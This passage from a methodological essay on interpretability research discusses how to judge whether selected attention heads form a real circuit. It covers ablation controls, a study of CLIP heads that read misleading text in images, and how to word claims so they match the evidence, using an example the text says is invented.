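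The main selections used 89 to 99 different heads across all the questions, compared with 175 to 186 for the control, and the researchers take this as a sign of reproducibility. But the control ranked each head after a single patch of random numbers, whereas the main method averaged over tokens with the same part of speech. Averaging reduces noise, so it could make the main selections more consistent even if they reflected nothing about reasoning.

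The ablation results are dramatic. The model normally solved 21 of the 32 problems with written working. It solved none when the researchers removed the heads chosen by the match between distributions, and 12 when they removed equally many random heads. That difference is too large to be luck, but the test has three limits:

- The researchers chose the heads separately for each question and then removed them on that same question, so the test used no held-out data.
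- Removing the heads chosen with random numbers left only four correct answers. With 32 questions, the difference between four and zero could easily be chance (p = 0.125 by a sign test).
- Removing the selected heads also cut accuracy on bare sums from 34% to 9%, while removing random heads left it unchanged.

The study acknowledges that these heads aren't specific to reasoning. Its results support a claim such as "removing these heads disrupts how the model solves word problems and sums". Researchers would need to repeat the selection on a second set of questions before calling it reproducible. To call the heads part of a reasoning mechanism, they would have to show that the heads do more than help the model produce numbers.

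### What an unstable list can rule out

A localised circuit may exist even if the list of heads changes with every sample. Work on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, provides a test case. Writing "Goose" across a photo of a cat can make such a model label the cat as a goose. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the heads that process the writing.

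They trained a network to break each head's output into features and scored the features in two ways. The clarity score uses CLIP to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are. It tends to be low for features that respond to text, because images with similar writing can show unrelated things. The text attribution score measures how much a feature's activation depends on the parts of an image that contain writing. They then selected heads whose scores stood out from the rest of their layer and shifted those heads' attention away from the image.

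Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, intervening on the selected heads improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. The 46.9% figure is the largest of 20 results, so the typical improvement could be much smaller, but the intervention is good evidence that these heads help the text override the picture.

If the selection had instead changed with every sample of images, one possible reason would be that the method compares each head only with others in its layer. If half the heads in a layer read text, none would stand out much, and small errors would determine which ones the method selected. Text reading would still be confined to that layer. Another possible reason is that few of the sampled images contained writing, so the heads that read text had little to respond to. Liu and colleagues use this dependence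 on text in a second version of their intervention, which suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text.

Two lists can account for the same effect without having any heads in common. In the symbol task, Li and colleagues found that L10H2 alone reproduced the effect of the count when the Bs came first, scoring 0.974 on a scale where 1 is an exact match. The set they selected for prompts with the Cs first has 12 heads and doesn't include L10H2, but patching those 12 heads on the prompts with the Bs first still scored 0.958. The larger set had the advantage of its size, but judged only by their Jaccard index of zero, the two sets would have seemed unrelated.

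Instability does count against one kind of circuit. If a few heads had large effects on every prompt, even a small sample would usually find them. To go further and argue that no small set of heads accounts for a behaviour, a researcher would need to:

1. Show that the same procedure finds a stable list in a model where a small circuit is known to exist.
2. Increase the number of prompts until sampling error is too small to explain the changes.
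3. Remove the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 heads together on held-out prompts, and compare the damage with that from matched random sets.
4. Check for backups by scoring the remaining heads again after each removal.

If the damage then grew only gradually, and small selected sets did no more harm than random ones, it would be fair to write "we found no small set of heads that accounts for this behaviour". "No localised circuit exists" would still be too strong, because the search covered only whole heads, and the behaviour might depend on MLP blocks or on particular directions within many heads.

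### From finding to sentence

In the invented example, L14H10 ranked in the top 20 in six of ten runs. The table shows how the wording of a claim should depend on what the researcher did and found.

| Finding | Sentence it supports | Sentence that would overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| It is in all ten lists, but every run used the same eight prompts. | "Our code gives the same ranking each time." | "L14H10 is robust across ten seeds." |
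| It is in six of ten lists from different prompts with one template. | "With this template, L14H10 made the top 20 in six of ten runs of eight prompts." | "L14H10 is consistently important for the task." |
| It is in all six lists from one template and none of the four from another. | "L14H10 recurred with one template and not with the other." | "L14H10 recurs in 60% of runs." |
| It recurs when the score is attention to names. | "L14H10 often attends to names." | "The model uses L14H10 to find the right name." |
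| It recurs at the same index in three of six retrained models, about as often as chance predicts. | "We found no evidence that the index matters." | "Training rediscovers L14H10." |
| Removing it on held-out prompts does more damage than removing other heads in its layer. | "L14H10 contributes to the answer on these prompts." | "L14H10 works out who received the gift." |
| Removing it does equal damage on unrelated tasks. | "L14H10 contributes to several tasks." | "L14H10 is a name-copying head." |
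| Copying its output into another prompt switches the answer to the donor's, and the controls don't. | "L14H10 carries information that can determine the answer." | "L14H10 computes the answer." |
| It never recurs, and removing it changes little. | "We detected no effect of removing L14H10 alone." | "L14H10 plays no part in the task." |

If a paper calls L14H10 a "recipient head", later papers may repeat the name without mentioning the limits of the original test. Until someone has tested what the head does, a neutral label such as "the head with the largest ablation effect" avoids this problem.

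A short results paragraph can answer the five questions. The one below continues the invented example, so its numbers are made up. It assumes that the researcher used two templates and later ran an ablation on new prompts.

> We scored all 1,024 heads by mean ablation in ten runs of eight prompts, with no prompt repeated and five runs from each of two templates. L14H10 reached the top 20 in six runs (60%, 95% interval 26% to 88%), four with the first template and two with the second. When we shuffled head indices within layers, at least one head reached six appearances in 8% of shuffles, so recurrence alone does not rule out chance. We then chose L14H10 for a single follow-up test and removed it on 100 new prompts, 50 from each template. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.09 nats (95% interval 0.07 to 0.11). Removing each of the other 31 heads in layer 14 lowered it by 0.01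 nats on average and by 0.05 at most. On 100 subject-verb agreement prompts, 94 of which the model normally gets right, removing L14H10 lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.02 nats (0.00 to 0.04). The effect was 0.07 nats larger on the main task (0.04 to 0.10). We conclude that L14H10 contributes to the answer in this model with these two templates, and that it contributes less to subject-verb agreement. We did not test what the head reads, whether its output can change the answer to another prompt, whether other heads compensate for its removal, or whether retrained models develop a similar head.

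The paragraph includes the 8% even though it weakens the case for recurrence. The conclusion is based on the new prompts, so it doesn't depend on the recurrence being significant.
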